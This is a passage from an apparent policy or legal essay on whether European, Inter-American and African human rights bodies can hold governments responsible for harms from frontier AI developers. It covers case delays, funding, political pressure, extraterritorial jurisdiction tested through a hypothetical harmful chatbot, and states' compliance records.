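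The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *58th and 59th Activity Reports* list nine decisions on the merits, that is, on whether a state had violated the Charter. Going by the year in each complaint's number, the median decision took about seven years. The oldest complaint, brought on behalf of people affected by two dams in Sudan, dated from 2013. In 2025 the Commission also ruled that two complaints from 2015 were admissible, which allowed it to start considering their merits after ten years.

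The table gives these times and shows when each body would have decided a complaint that reached it on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Body | Time from complaint to decision | Decision on a complaint from 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| European Court, impact cases | 28 months on average | March 2025 |
| Inter-American Commission, Lenahan case | About five and a half years | Mid-2028 |
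| African Commission | About seven years (median of nine decisions) | Late 2029 |
| African Court, Abidjan waste case | About seven years | Early 2030 |
| Inter-American Commission and Court, La Oroya case | Almost 17 years | Late 2039 |

Time spent in the national courts beforehand can add several years to each figure.

Developers work on a much shorter timescale. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Neither company slowed down later in 2026. At one release every three months, a developer would release nine more models during an average impact case in Strasbourg. By the time of the judgment, it might no longer offer the model that caused the harm.

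### Money and staff

The European Court of Human Rights' *Budget* page puts its 2025 budget at 88.5 million euros, or roughly 100 million dollars, not counting the building. That pays for judges, staff, translation, legal aid and fact-finding on every kind of human rights complaint from 46 states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars.

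The Organization of American States (OAS) spent 165.2 million dollars in 2025 on work ranging from election observation to countering drug trafficking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026), the United States owes 49.99 per cent of the Regular Fund, which pays the organisation's running costs from members' dues. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights gets 58 per cent of its budget from the Regular Fund and 41 per cent from donors, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If the United States paid its dues in full, they would cover about 29 per cent of the Commission's budget.

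The United States has not been paying its dues in full. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Trump administration paid 29.2 million of the 46.3 million dollars due for the 2025 financial year, and by March 2026 it had paid a similar share for 2026. The administration requested nothing for 2027, although Congress could still provide money. American funding, including voluntary contributions, fell from 90.3 million dollars in 2024 to an estimated 51.6 million in 2025.

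US agencies also ended 31 OAS projects, mostly in development and security, and more than 50 people lost their jobs. The Commission's lawyers were not the main target, but the Commission depends on the same Regular Fund. The OAS has no real penalty for late payment, so the United States can pay less and keep its vote.

The African Commission has far less money than either. Member states provide only 50.2 per cent of the 580,000 dollars a year that it says it needs, a figure so low that it probably excludes salaries. Its eleven part-time commissioners rely on a secretariat of 31 regular staff and 21 temporary helpers, such as interns, volunteers and secondees. The Commission has asked for 90 posts, but the African Union approved the present structure of 46 in 2009 and has not funded all of them. The five posts the Commission was trying to fill were for two lawyers, an interpreter, a driver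 and a receptionist.

By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff. Judges and commissioners do not need their own engineers if the parties bring expert witnesses, as they do in court cases about asbestos and nuclear power. But a commission writing standards has no parties to bring experts, so it has to find them itself.

These shortages also weaken the argument that soft law is quick. In the year to October 2025, the African Commission extended the deadlines for five studies and reviews, on subjects including prisons and the death penalty. Its investigators had to work online when examining atrocities in Sudan because they lacked the money and logistics to travel. The secretariat reported finishing 68 of its 77 planned activities for 2025, so the delays are due more to a lack of resources than to idleness.

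### The United States and the OAS

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belongs to. At the OAS General Assembly that June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau suggested that the United States might leave the OAS unless it did more about crises such as those in Venezuela and Haiti.

The first results came in January 2026, when the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations (*President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies on the list redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, or accused them of promoting agendas contrary to American interests. One of them is the Venice Commission, through which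 the Council of Europe advises governments on constitutional law (Kyiv Independent, *Trump pulls US from 66 'wasteful' international organizations, targeting Venice Commission, UN*, 2026).

The OAS was not on the list, but the review continues. Leaving takes two years, as it did for Nicaragua, which left in 2023 after the General Assembly declared that its elections lacked democratic legitimacy. The Inter-American Commission can examine American conduct only while the United States belongs to the OAS, so after a US departure no regional body could take up a new complaint about how the US government supervises OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

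The administration has also objected to what the Inter-American Commission discusses. On 13 March 2026 the Commission held a hearing on American military strikes against boats that the United States said were carrying drugs. In a State Department statement, *IACHR Thematic Hearing On U.S. Counternarcotics Operations In The Caribbean*, Pigott (2026) said the Commission had "strayed far outside its mandate". Pigott argued that the strikes fell under the law of war, not human rights law, and that the hearing interfered with cases in American courts. The second objection could apply equally to a hearing on chatbots, because families are already suing developers in those courts.

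The Intercept (2026) reports that the United States withdrew money from the Commission in 2019 because it promoted the legalisation of abortion. Stuardo Ralón, the Commission's president, told the outlet that the Commission was under no American pressure. He may be right, since it held the hearing on the boats anyway. But any commissioner planning work on American AI companies will know that the United States pays almost half the dues.

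### European governments, the Strasbourg Court and migration

In May 2025 the leaders of nine EU countries, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter complaining that the European Court had extended the Convention too far and made it hard to expel foreign criminals. Justice ministers discussed the subject in Strasbourg that December. On 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, the foreign ministers of all 46 member states adopted a declaration on migration by consensus (Kanstinger, 2026, *Committee of Ministers*).

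The declaration sets out how governments think the Convention should apply to migrants. Reuters' *Ministers adopt new interpretation of migrants’ rights in European legal system* (2026) reported that it could make some deportations easier, including to "return hubs" in third countries, and that critics expect it to weaken protection. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* says the declaration imposes nothing on the judges but encourages them to comply. Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe adopts Chişinău Declaration on migration and human rights* (2026) says it also reaffirms support for the Court's independence.

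The Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, told journalists in January 2026 that only about 1.5 per cent of its pending cases concern migration. If 46 governments can unite behind a declaration over so few cases, sceptics can reasonably ask how governments would respond to a judgment requiring France to restrict Mistral.

The comparison has limits. Governments resent the migration judgments because they block policies that many voters want. Most European countries have no frontier developer, and a ruling that required firmer control of American companies might suit them. At the same Chișinău meeting, the EU ratified the Framework Convention on AI. The United Kingdom is a bigger worry for supporters of the Court. The Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to leave the European Convention, and Reform UK, which led national opinion polls for much of that year, also wants to leave. If either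 party took the country out, no regional court could hear cases about new violations by the UK, where Google DeepMind is based.

Both governments and activists have criticised the African Commission. In 2018 the African Union's Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, made it withdraw the observer status of the Coalition of African Lesbians and reminded it that it was not independent of the organs that created it. Activists think it is too timid. *Continental lobbies say AU organs a weak link in defending democracy* (Osen, 2025) reported that in November 2025 a coalition of 26 organisations and 31 activists accused it of failing its founding mandate.

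### Regulators, home-state law and deals between governments

A national regulator can act without waiting for a final judgment, and one has got a developer to change its practices faster than any regional human rights body has. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training.

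The EU's AI Office has broader powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Sceptics like this arrangement because the office employs technical specialists and deals with developers directly.

Home-state law can go further, because it applies where companies train their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use only internally. The Framework Convention may not cover such models. But California's penalties are capped at a million dollars per violation, which is small for companies of this size. In December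 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some sceptics think that even home-state law will fail without an agreement between the United States and China, because each government fears that its own restrictions would let the other pull ahead. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping showed in November 2024 that a narrow understanding was possible, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They reached it without a victim having to bring a case to court, but it was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections.

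The venues that sceptics prefer, such as national regulators, Californian law and talks between Washington and Beijing, clearly suit frontier AI better when a decision is urgent or technical. But they depend on governments that may not want to act. A president can tell a regulator to stop, and two great powers could make a deal that served only themselves. A patient in Nairobi has no say in Californian law or in those talks. At a regional body, an ordinary person can bring a complaint that makes a government answer for failing to act, and if it succeeds, the government may have to use the regulators that sceptics prefer.

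### Faster procedures and older victories

Defenders of the regional bodies point out that all three systems have emergency procedures. When someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, the European Court can order a state to do or stop something while the case is pending. It issued such an order, called an interim measure, on the evening of 14 June 2022 for an Iraqi asylum seeker whom Britain was about to fly to Rwanda, and the flight did not take off.

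These procedures are quick because they cover only a narrow set of cases. In 2025 the IACHR received 1,969 requests for precautionary measures, its equivalent, and granted 73. The measures protect people at serious and urgent risk of irreparable harm. A journalist whom anonymous users were threatening with AI-generated videos might qualify, but a person who only feared the next frontier model would not.

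The African Commission issued provisional measures in only one case in the year to October 2025. It also sent governments 44 letters of urgent appeal, and its report records nine replies. Zambia did not answer a letter about lead waste in the mining town of Kabwe.

Advisory opinions are more promising for frontier AI, because they require neither a victim nor a judgment from a national court. Chile and Colombia waited about two and a half years for the Inter-American Court's opinion on climate change, and an earlier opinion on the environment took 20 months. New AI models are released faster than that, but an opinion can address a whole industry. Mexico requested one in 2022 on the duties of states and private companies in the arms trade, which is a useful example for a question about AI developers.

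Slow judgments have also changed the law on other technologies. James Malone, a British antiques dealer, discovered during a criminal trial that the police had tapped his phone. No statute set out when they could do so. He complained to Strasbourg in 1979 and won in 1984, and Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act the following year. The European Court's judgment required clear legal rules on secret surveillance, and the Court made a similar demand almost four decades later in the Moscow facial recognition case.

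A duty to test models before release, or to investigate when one harms someone, could last just as long, because it would not depend on which model was on sale. The sceptics have a stronger case about decisions that officials must make in the weeks before a release, because no regional body has the staff or the powers to make them.

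## Whether these bodies can reach conduct in another country

A regional body must decide whether a government owed the victim a duty before it can consider what that government should have done about a developer. Under human rights law, a state has duties towards people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people in its territory. Frontier developers have users almost everywhere, so many of the people harmed by a model will live outside its developer's home country.

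Suppose a company in San Francisco releases a chatbot that gives confident but dangerous medical advice. It persuades a user in Lyon, another in Bogotá and a third in Nairobi to stop taking their epilepsy medicine. Each has a severe seizure and suffers permanent brain damage. The company had found the fault in tests before release and had told a US federal agency, which did nothing. Doctors in all three cities had warned their health ministries about earlier patients.

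Each user could complain about two governments. The state where the user lives has duties towards everyone on its territory, so it can be a respondent even though the company is abroad. The users have never been on US territory, so a complaint against the United States works only if US duties extend to people in other countries, which lawyers call extraterritorial jurisdiction. The complaint against the United States matters because only the US government can easily regulate how the company trains and tests its model.

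### Complaints against France, Colombia and Kenya

The Lyon user could take France to the European Court of Human Rights, and France could not object that the company is American. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a climate change case, the Court accepted that Portugal had jurisdiction over people living there, although emissions from all over the world cause the warming they complained about. But the Court treats responsibility as a separate question, so the user would still have to show that France failed to do something reasonable, such as warning the public or ordering the company to fix the product.

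The user would have to sue in France first, and might not need to go further. French administrative courts can award damages when the state fails to act on a known danger. In 2016 the Conseil d'État, the highest of these courts, held the state liable for leaving Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts, on the market for too long. The doctors' warnings about the chatbot would similarly be evidence of a known danger.

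France probably could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the EU supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Nobody can bring a complaint against the EU in Strasbourg, because the EU has not joined the European Convention, but the European Court held in *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999) that states remain responsible for Convention rights after they transfer powers to an international organisation. French regulators also keep powers of their own over consumer protection and personal data.

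Colombia has accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, so the Bogotá user could also obtain a binding judgment. The user could start with a *tutela*, a procedure in which a judge must rule within ten days on a request to protect a fundamental right. If national remedies failed, the complaint would go to the Inter-American Commission and perhaps, many years later, to the Court. The Court showed in the Miskito divers case that it expects states to supervise dangerous private businesses, so Colombia would have to explain why it ignored its own doctors.

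The Nairobi user could complain about Kenya to the African Commission, but would probably get only recommendations. Kenya has not made the declaration that would let individuals go directly to the African Court. The Commission can take a case to the Court itself, but rarely does. It did so for the Ogiek, a forest people whom Kenya had evicted.

The Abidjan waste case, *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and Others v. Côte d'Ivoire*, would help the Nairobi user. The African Court held that states must protect people's lives from "foreign companies operating on their territory". Kenya might reply that a company with no office or server in the country does not operate there. That reply would be unconvincing if the company charges Kenyan customers. Kenyan courts have also already let proceedings against Meta go ahead.

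### Control over territory or people

The European Court developed its test for extraterritorial jurisdiction mostly in cases about soldiers and police, so the test is awkward to apply to technology companies. In April 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 people. One survivor and relatives of some of the dead filed a complaint against 17 European members of NATO. In *Banković v. Belgium* (2001), the Court rejected the complaint because an air strike did not bring the people it hit within the attacking states' jurisdiction.

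The Court took a broader view in *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011). British forces took responsibility for security in south-east Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The Court held that this gave the United Kingdom duties towards civilians who died in its soldiers' security operations in and around Basra.

A state now has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it effectively controls an area, usually through its army, or when its agents have authority and control over a person. Custody is the clearest example of control over a person, but the Court has also included targeted killings, such as Russia's poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London.

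A state does not gain jurisdiction over people abroad just because its ordinary decisions affect them. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by a Syrian family whom Belgium had refused visas. Two years later, in a case about French women and children in camps in north-eastern Syria, it held that France's ability to bring them home did not give France jurisdiction over their ill-treatment there. A decision not to regulate a chatbot resembles these cases much more than it resembles an arrest or a shooting.

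The United States is not a party to the European Convention, so no version of the European test would help the three users against it. The test matters for developers in Europe, such as Google DeepMind and Mistral. If the chatbot had come from London, the Lyon user would probably want to complain about the United Kingdom as well as France.

### Duarte Agostinho and the refusal to go further

*Duarte Agostinho* would be an obstacle to that complaint. Six young people living in Portugal brought the case against their own country and 32 others, arguing that all were doing too little about climate change. They later withdrew their complaint against Ukraine because of the war, and the Grand Chamber declared the rest of the case inadmissible in April 2024.

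The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the applicants that states have ultimate control over public and private activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases, and that those emissions affect people abroad, who have no say in the emitting state's politics. It also called climate change a problem of "a truly existential nature for humankind". But it held that none of this justified a new ground of jurisdiction. Anyone who wants to base a duty towards foreigners on the risk of human extinction from AI would have to explain why that risk should count for more than climate change.

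The applicants had proposed that a state should have jurisdiction whenever it controls a person's "Convention interests", such as life and health. The Court replied that a state must control the person, because otherwise almost anyone in the world could complain about almost any state's climate policy, and states could not foresee whom they owed duties to. Some intervening organisations suggested a narrower rule covering only people in countries that are parties to the Convention, but the Court found that artificial. The applicants' EU citizenship did not establish jurisdiction either, even though most of the respondents were EU states.

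The applicants also argued that a case against Portugal alone would achieve little. The Court answered that people would not lose protection, because each state is responsible for its own share of the problem.

Parts of this reasoning apply poorly to AI. The Court stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as transport, housing and farming, and that harm abroad is difficult to trace to any one source. A chatbot comes from one company, and the company's records can show exactly what the chatbot told a user. The Court also limited its reasoning to climate change and left open how it would treat more localised environmental harm across a border. A lawyer could compare the London developer to a chemical plant that poisons a river just before it flows into another country.

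The Court's answer about shares is also less persuasive for AI. Portugal can cut its own emissions, but France has no share in the training of a British model and can only keep the product off the French market.

Even so, the complaint against the United Kingdom would probably fail. Britain has no control over a person typing in Lyon, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would raise the same fear of unlimited duties. A commentary on Verfassungsblog describes the outcome of the climate case as predictable from the Court's earlier decisions, and the judges would have to depart from those decisions to help the Lyon user.

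The case also failed against Portugal, where jurisdiction was not in doubt, because the applicants had not tried any national remedies. They argued that Portuguese remedies were too uncertain, but the Court pointed out that Portugal's constitution protects the environment and that Portuguese law lets people sue in the public interest. Mere doubts about the chances of success do not excuse applicants from trying. If lawyers for people harmed by AI go straight to Strasbourg to save time, they should expect the same answer.

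### Intercepted data

Privacy cases can turn out differently. *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) concerned an American living in Florida and an Italian living in Berlin who believed British intelligence agencies had intercepted their communications. A British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because the two men were outside the country.

The European Court held that any interference with the applicants' privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies intercepted, searched and examined the messages. It compared this to the search of a house, which happens where the house is even if the owner is abroad. The complaints therefore fell within British territorial jurisdiction, and the Court did not need to extend the rules on jurisdiction abroad. It found a violation of Article 8.

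This could be important for AI because people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. If British agencies collected the Nairobi user's conversations from a data centre near London, the user could complain about the United Kingdom without having left Kenya. If the company misused the conversations, the case would be harder, because the applicants in 2023 complained about the state's own agencies. A lawyer could argue that Britain must also protect private data on servers in Britain from misuse by companies, but the Court does not appear to have decided this.

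The reasoning would not help with the seizures. Even if the model ran on a server in London, the user suffered the brain damage at home.

### The African Charter's missing clause

Under the European and American Conventions, a state owes duties only to people within its jurisdiction, but the African Charter has no clause setting this limit. Abebe, writing about extraordinary rendition (the secret transfer of suspects between countries), argues that the Charter can create duties towards people abroad. The argument relies on the Charter's purpose and on Article 60, which directs the African Commission to draw inspiration from international human rights law.

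In practice the Commission has mostly dealt with situations that would also meet the European test. In 2003 it found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated the Charter in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, which their armies were occupying. Mohammed al-Asad, a Yemeni, complained that Djibouti had secretly detained him for the CIA, but the Commission rejected his complaint in 2014 because he had not proved that he was ever in Djibouti.

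The Commission went much further in its 2015 commentary on the right to life, the text that called for human control over autonomous weapons. The commentary says that a state's duty to protect people abroad can depend on whether the state controls the victim, the victim's rights or the perpetrator. It can also depend on whether the state's own conduct could foreseeably lead to an unlawful death. A government that can regulate a company on its territory would have control over the perpetrator. Control over the victim's rights is very close to the test that the European Court rejected in 2024.

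The commentary is soft law, and the Commission has not tested it against a government in a case like this one. In *Enforcement of Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations in the African Human Rights System*, Oloo and Vandenhole find too few cases to identify a distinctly African approach. They think African bodies still mostly follow the European models, although the Charter's wording leaves room for a broader approach.

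A broader approach would not help the Nairobi user against the United States, which is not a party to the Charter. But if a company in Johannesburg adapted an American model and sold it to clinics in Zambia, a Zambian patient could argue under it that South Africa should have supervised the company.

### The Americas: control over the activity

The Inter-American Court adopted a wider test in its November 2017 Advisory Opinion OC-23/17. Colombia had asked about large infrastructure projects in the Caribbean that could damage the sea and harm people in several countries. According to *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*, an article on the international law website Dipublico, the Court confirmed that control over territory or people creates jurisdiction. It also added a third basis, which applies when the state where the harm originates has "effective control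 over the activities carried out that caused the harm".

If a port or canal in one country pollutes another country's waters, only the first country's government can stop the pollution at its source. That government's jurisdiction therefore covers the victims if events on its territory caused the violation of their rights.

In its own summary of the opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights describes jurisdiction abroad as exceptional and calls for a restrictive analysis of the facts of each case. A commentary published on Dipublico reads the opinion more broadly, concluding that cross-border effects seem to be enough for jurisdiction, at least for environmental duties. The European Court considered the opinion in *Duarte Agostinho* but did not follow it, because its own case law does not recognise this idea of jurisdiction.

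The chatbot fits the Inter-American test fairly well. The US government has power over the company, and a federal agency knew about the fault. The user's conversations could show whether the advice led to the seizure. But pollution reaches people whether they want it or not, while the Bogotá user chose to open an app that Colombia could have restricted. That choice should matter little if the company concealed the fault. Applying an opinion about the environment to software would still be a considerable step.

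The main difficulty is that the opinion interprets the American Convention, which the United States has not ratified. The Bogotá user would therefore have to persuade the Inter-American Commission to apply the same idea under the American Declaration.

### What the Commission has done about private conduct in the United States

In *Jessica Lenahan (Gonzales) et al. v. United States* (2011), the United States argued before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that nothing in the American Declaration obliged it to prevent crimes by private individuals. It also argued that the police had acted properly on the information they had. The Commission rejected both arguments.

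The first argument would be an obvious defence in a case about an AI company, so the Commission's answer to it is a useful precedent. But the authorities in this case knew much more about who was in danger than an agency does when it knows that a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice. A court order named the dangerous man and the family he threatened, and the mother was on the phone to the police that evening.

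A petition from Mossville, a mostly African American community in Louisiana, is closer to a case about an AI developer. In 2005, residents complained that the authorities had allowed fourteen industrial plants to pollute the area. According to the petition, residents whose blood the government tested had on average three times the national level of dioxins, a group of highly toxic chemicals. The residents blame the government for approving the plants and regulating them too weakly, and a petitioner in an AI case might make a similar argument.

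In *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. United States* (2010), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights based its authority to examine a complaint against the United States on the American Declaration and the country's 1951 ratification of the OAS Charter.

The United States replied that the residents had misread the Declaration. It argued that international law contains no right to a healthy environment, and that even if such a right had become customary law, the United States would be exempt as a "persistent objector", a state that has opposed a rule from the start. It could make the same argument against a duty to protect foreigners from American software. More generally, the United States has long maintained that the Declaration is not binding.

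The way the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights treated an earlier settlement could be especially useful to petitioners in AI cases. In 1998 a chemical company paid 42.1 million dollars to around 80 residents over polluted groundwater. The United States cited the settlement as evidence that American law already offered remedies. The Commission disagreed, because a payment from a company does not remedy the state's own failure to regulate that company. On that reasoning, a settlement with a chatbot company would not prevent a family from bringing a complaint against the government.

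But the Commission rejected the residents' claims about life and health because the residents could have challenged the federal pollution standards in court, as their own organisation, Mossville Environmental Action Now, had done successfully in 2004. The Commission accepted only the claims about discrimination and private life, for which American courts offered no realistic remedy. A petitioner in an AI case would therefore need to challenge any federal safety standard that applied to the chatbot. Without such a standard, it would be easier to argue that American courts offered no way to complain.

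The Commission agreed in March 2010 to examine the remaining claims but does not appear to have decided them. Many of the residents moved away after the chemical company Sasol offered in 2013 to buy their homes.

### Harm outside American territory

Lenahan and the people of Mossville lived in the United States. The Commission has been far more cautious about harm that crosses the border. In 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier, a Canadian Inuit leader, and 62 other Inuit from Canada and Alaska petitioned the Commission, arguing that American greenhouse gas emissions were destroying the ice and snow their way of life depended on. The Commission declined to process the petition in 2006 but held a hearing on the subject in 2007.

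Even US residents may wait a long time for the Inter-American Commission to respond to a complaint about US climate policy. Jones Day's *American Youth Climate Litigants Take the International Stage as US Litigation Continues* (2025) describes a petition by young Americans who complain, among other things, that US courts never considered the merits of their claims. They were still waiting for a response in December 2025.

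The Inter-American Commission is more willing to act when American officials themselves harm people abroad. In *Coard v. United States* (1999), about people American forces detained in Grenada in 1983, it held that jurisdiction depends on a state's authority and control over a person, not on the person's nationality or location. In 2020 it found that the United States had violated the rights of Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian detained at Guantánamo Bay.

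A pending petition could test how far jurisdiction extends. The International Bar Association's *US presidency* reports that relatives of Alejandro Carranza Medina, a Colombian who died in an American strike on a boat in September 2025, complained to the Commission that December. If the Commission decides that killing someone from the air creates jurisdiction, it will go further than the European Court did in *Banković*. The decision would still concern a government's use of force rather than a company's product.

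The United States sent representatives to the Commission's March 2026 hearing on the strikes. The Intercept reports that the State Department's legal adviser, Carl Anderson, rebuked the Commission for holding the hearing, and that a spokesperson told it to work through its decades-old petitions instead. The petition from Mossville residents is among those that have faced long delays.

### The three users against the United States

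All three users could petition the Inter-American Commission, since its rules do not require victims to come from the Americas. They could reasonably argue that the Declaration covers them. In the Mossville case, the Commission said it interprets the Declaration in light of later developments in human rights law, and OC-23/17 is one of these. The 2019 report on business and human rights by the Commission's rapporteur also supports duties for the countries where companies are based.

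The Commission would still have to combine a state's duty to control private actors, as in Lenahan's case, with jurisdiction over people abroad, two ideas it has so far mostly treated separately. The United States would contest both. The table shows the most likely results.

| User | Complaint against the state where the user lives | Complaint against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | France, before the European Court. Jurisdiction based on territory. A binding judgment is possible if officials ignored specific warnings. | Inter-American Commission. Jurisdiction based on control over the activity. Probably inadmissible. |
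| Bogotá | Colombia, before the Inter-American Commission and then the Court. Jurisdiction based on territory. A binding judgment is possible, but probably after many years. | Same body and test. Uncertain, with recommendations at most. |
| Nairobi | Kenya, before the African Commission. Jurisdiction based on territory. Recommendations are the most likely success. | Same body and test. Probably inadmissible. |

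The Bogotá user has slightly better prospects against the United States because Colombia belongs to the OAS and asked for the 2017 opinion. The Commission could present the case as a matter between two OAS members. This would be harder with a user in France or Kenya, although the legal test would be the same.

A user in Fresno with the same injury would have a stronger case than any of them, because the United States has jurisdiction over people in California. That user's petition could ask the Inter-American Commission to recommend that companies correct serious faults before release. If the US government followed the recommendation, people in Lyon, Bogotá and Nairobi would be safer too, because they use the same model.

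## Whether states carry out what these bodies decide

A petition by the user in Fresno would protect people in Lyon, Bogotá and Nairobi only if the US government followed the Inter-American Commission's recommendations. Binding judgments also depend on governments, because no regional court has its own police or bailiffs. All three systems keep some record of what states do after a decision. The European record is the most detailed, and the African one has the most gaps.

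### Europe: governments supervise one another

Within six months of a final judgment by the European Court, the losing state must send the Committee of Ministers either an action plan, listing the measures it intends to take and a timetable, or an action report explaining why it has already done enough. A department of the Council of Europe helps states prepare their measures, and the Committee discusses the hardest cases at quarterly meetings. Campaign groups and national human rights institutions can submit their own assessments, and did so 225 times in 2025. An AI safety group could submit one after a judgment about an AI developer.

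Supervision covers two kinds of measures. Individual measures remedy the violation for the applicant, for example by paying compensation or reopening a trial. General measures prevent the same violation from happening to others, and often require a new law. The Committee calls a case "leading" if it reveals a new problem that needs general measures, and "repetitive" if a leading case already covers the problem. A judgment that a government had failed to regulate AI developers would almost certainly be a leading case.

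According to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026), the Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025, including 194 leading cases. At the end of the year, 3,889 cases against member states were still open. Of these, 1,162 were leading cases, 13 more than a year earlier. Of the open leading cases, 526 had been open for more than five years.

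A case can stay open even after a government has begun to act on the judgment. In the great majority of open cases, the Committee is mainly waiting for general measures, some of them complex. By the end of 2025, Italy had adopted urgent legislation on the polluted part of Campania and Switzerland had strengthened its climate laws, but both cases remained open.

The Committee also tracks compensation. It registered 831 payments in 2025, 599 of them made on time. At the end of the year it still awaited confirmation of payment in 1,066 cases, and in 691 of them the deadline had passed more than six months earlier. Ukraine and Azerbaijan account for over half of the 1,066. The war has made it hard for Ukraine to find applicants and pay them. Azerbaijan stopped replying to the Committee after March 2025, with almost 400 cases open.

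These figures leave out Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in March 2022 but which remains responsible for violations up to 16 September of that year. At the end of 2025 it had 3,025 open cases, nearly 44 per cent of the Committee's caseload, and owed more than three billion euros, including interest and awards to other states. Russia stopped communicating with the Committee about judgments in March 2022. The European Court's best-known ruling on an AI technology, in the Moscow facial recognition case, came sixteen months later and binds a government that no longer responds to the Committee. Google recently won a case over the heavy fines Russia imposed on it for not taking down online content, but it too has little prospect of Russian cooperation.

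A current member can also refuse to carry out a judgment. Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist, has been in detention since 2017. The European Court called for his release in 2019, and in 2022, at the Committee's request, it ruled that Turkey had failed to comply. The Committee discussed his case at every human rights meeting and every ordinary meeting in 2025, without concrete progress. The only stronger legal steps it has left are suspending or expelling Turkey.

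The two European countries with frontier developers have much better records. At the end of 2025 the United Kingdom had 12 open cases, seven of them leading, and France had 28, 18 of them leading. The Committee has closed 497 of the 509 British cases it has received. One group of British cases still open, on investigations into killings by security forces in Northern Ireland, dates from a 2001 judgment. Another concerns police storage of DNA profiles, fingerprints and photographs, an issue on which Britain first lost in 2008.

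### The Americas: the Court supervises its own judgments

The Inter-American Court itself supervises whether states comply with its judgments. It usually gives the state a year to file a first report on compliance, and the victims and the Inter-American Commission can then comment. The judges also call the parties to private hearings, as they did in May 2025 (Inter-American Court, 2025). According to its report for 2023, the Court keeps a case open until the state has carried out every measure. This rule is demanding because one judgment may order a government to pay compensation, apologise in public, train officials, prosecute offenders and amend a law.

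According to the Inter-American Court, 77 of the cases under supervision in December 2023, about 26 per cent, had only one or two measures outstanding. Most of these measures were difficult, such as prosecuting those responsible, finding the remains of missing people, or guaranteeing that the violation would not happen again, which can include passing new laws. A count of closed cases would therefore miss much of what these states had done.

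Basch, Filippini, Laya and colleagues (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection*, measured compliance with each remedy rather than with each case as a whole. They examined remedies from the Commission, the Court and friendly settlements between 2001 and 2006. States had complied fully with 36 per cent of them, partly with 14 per cent and not at all with 50 per cent. States paid money much more readily than they investigated and punished offenders. The study is old and mixes binding orders with recommendations, but it shows that a single compliance rate for a whole case can hide large differences between remedies.

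If a state defies the Court openly, the judges can only report it to the political bodies of the OAS. Nicaragua ignored orders the Court issued between 2022 and 2024 to protect 115 people. The Spanish-language news site Monitoreamos reported that the Court declared Nicaragua in "permanent contempt", told the Court's president to report in person to the OAS Permanent Council, and urged the Council to demand compliance.

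The Inter-American Commission follows up its own recommendations, which are the strongest outcome available against the United States or Canada. Its 2025 figures list 156 published reports on the merits of cases. States had complied fully with 13 of them (8.3 per cent) and partially with 62.8 per cent, while compliance was still pending for 28.2 per cent. Partial compliance can mean that a state has done almost everything recommended or has taken a single step.

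These 156 cases are not a fair sample of the Commission's work, because they leave out those where the government acted promptly and many that went to the Court. The Commission normally publishes such a report after the state has had time to comply but has not done enough, and it can send the worst cases to the Court if the state accepts the Court's jurisdiction.

States have no better record of carrying out the recommendations in the Inter-American Commission's country reports. Brazil had fully carried out one of 32 and partly carried out 13. El Salvador had fully carried out none of its 23. These recommendations may be the closest existing model for general advice on regulating AI, because the Commission can use them to call for policy changes even when there is no particular victim.

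Friendly settlements look more promising. In 2025 states made progress on 113 measures they had agreed to in settlements and completed 69 of them, although Colombia accounted for 74 of the 113. The Commission left out measures on which nothing happened, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. Still, a government may find it easier to carry out a promise it negotiated, such as one to supervise chatbots more closely, than a recommendation it opposed from the start.

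### The African Commission: few answers and late reports

The African Commission gives a state 180 days to report on what it has done about a decision, but for most of the Commission's history nobody collected the answers systematically. *An Analysis of State Compliance with the Recommendations of the African Commission* (Louw, 2005) was the first coordinated attempt to measure compliance, largely through interviews. It found full compliance in 14 per cent of cases, partial compliance in 20 per cent and none in 66 per cent. Those results are more than twenty years old and describe a period when the Commission had no system for following up its decisions.

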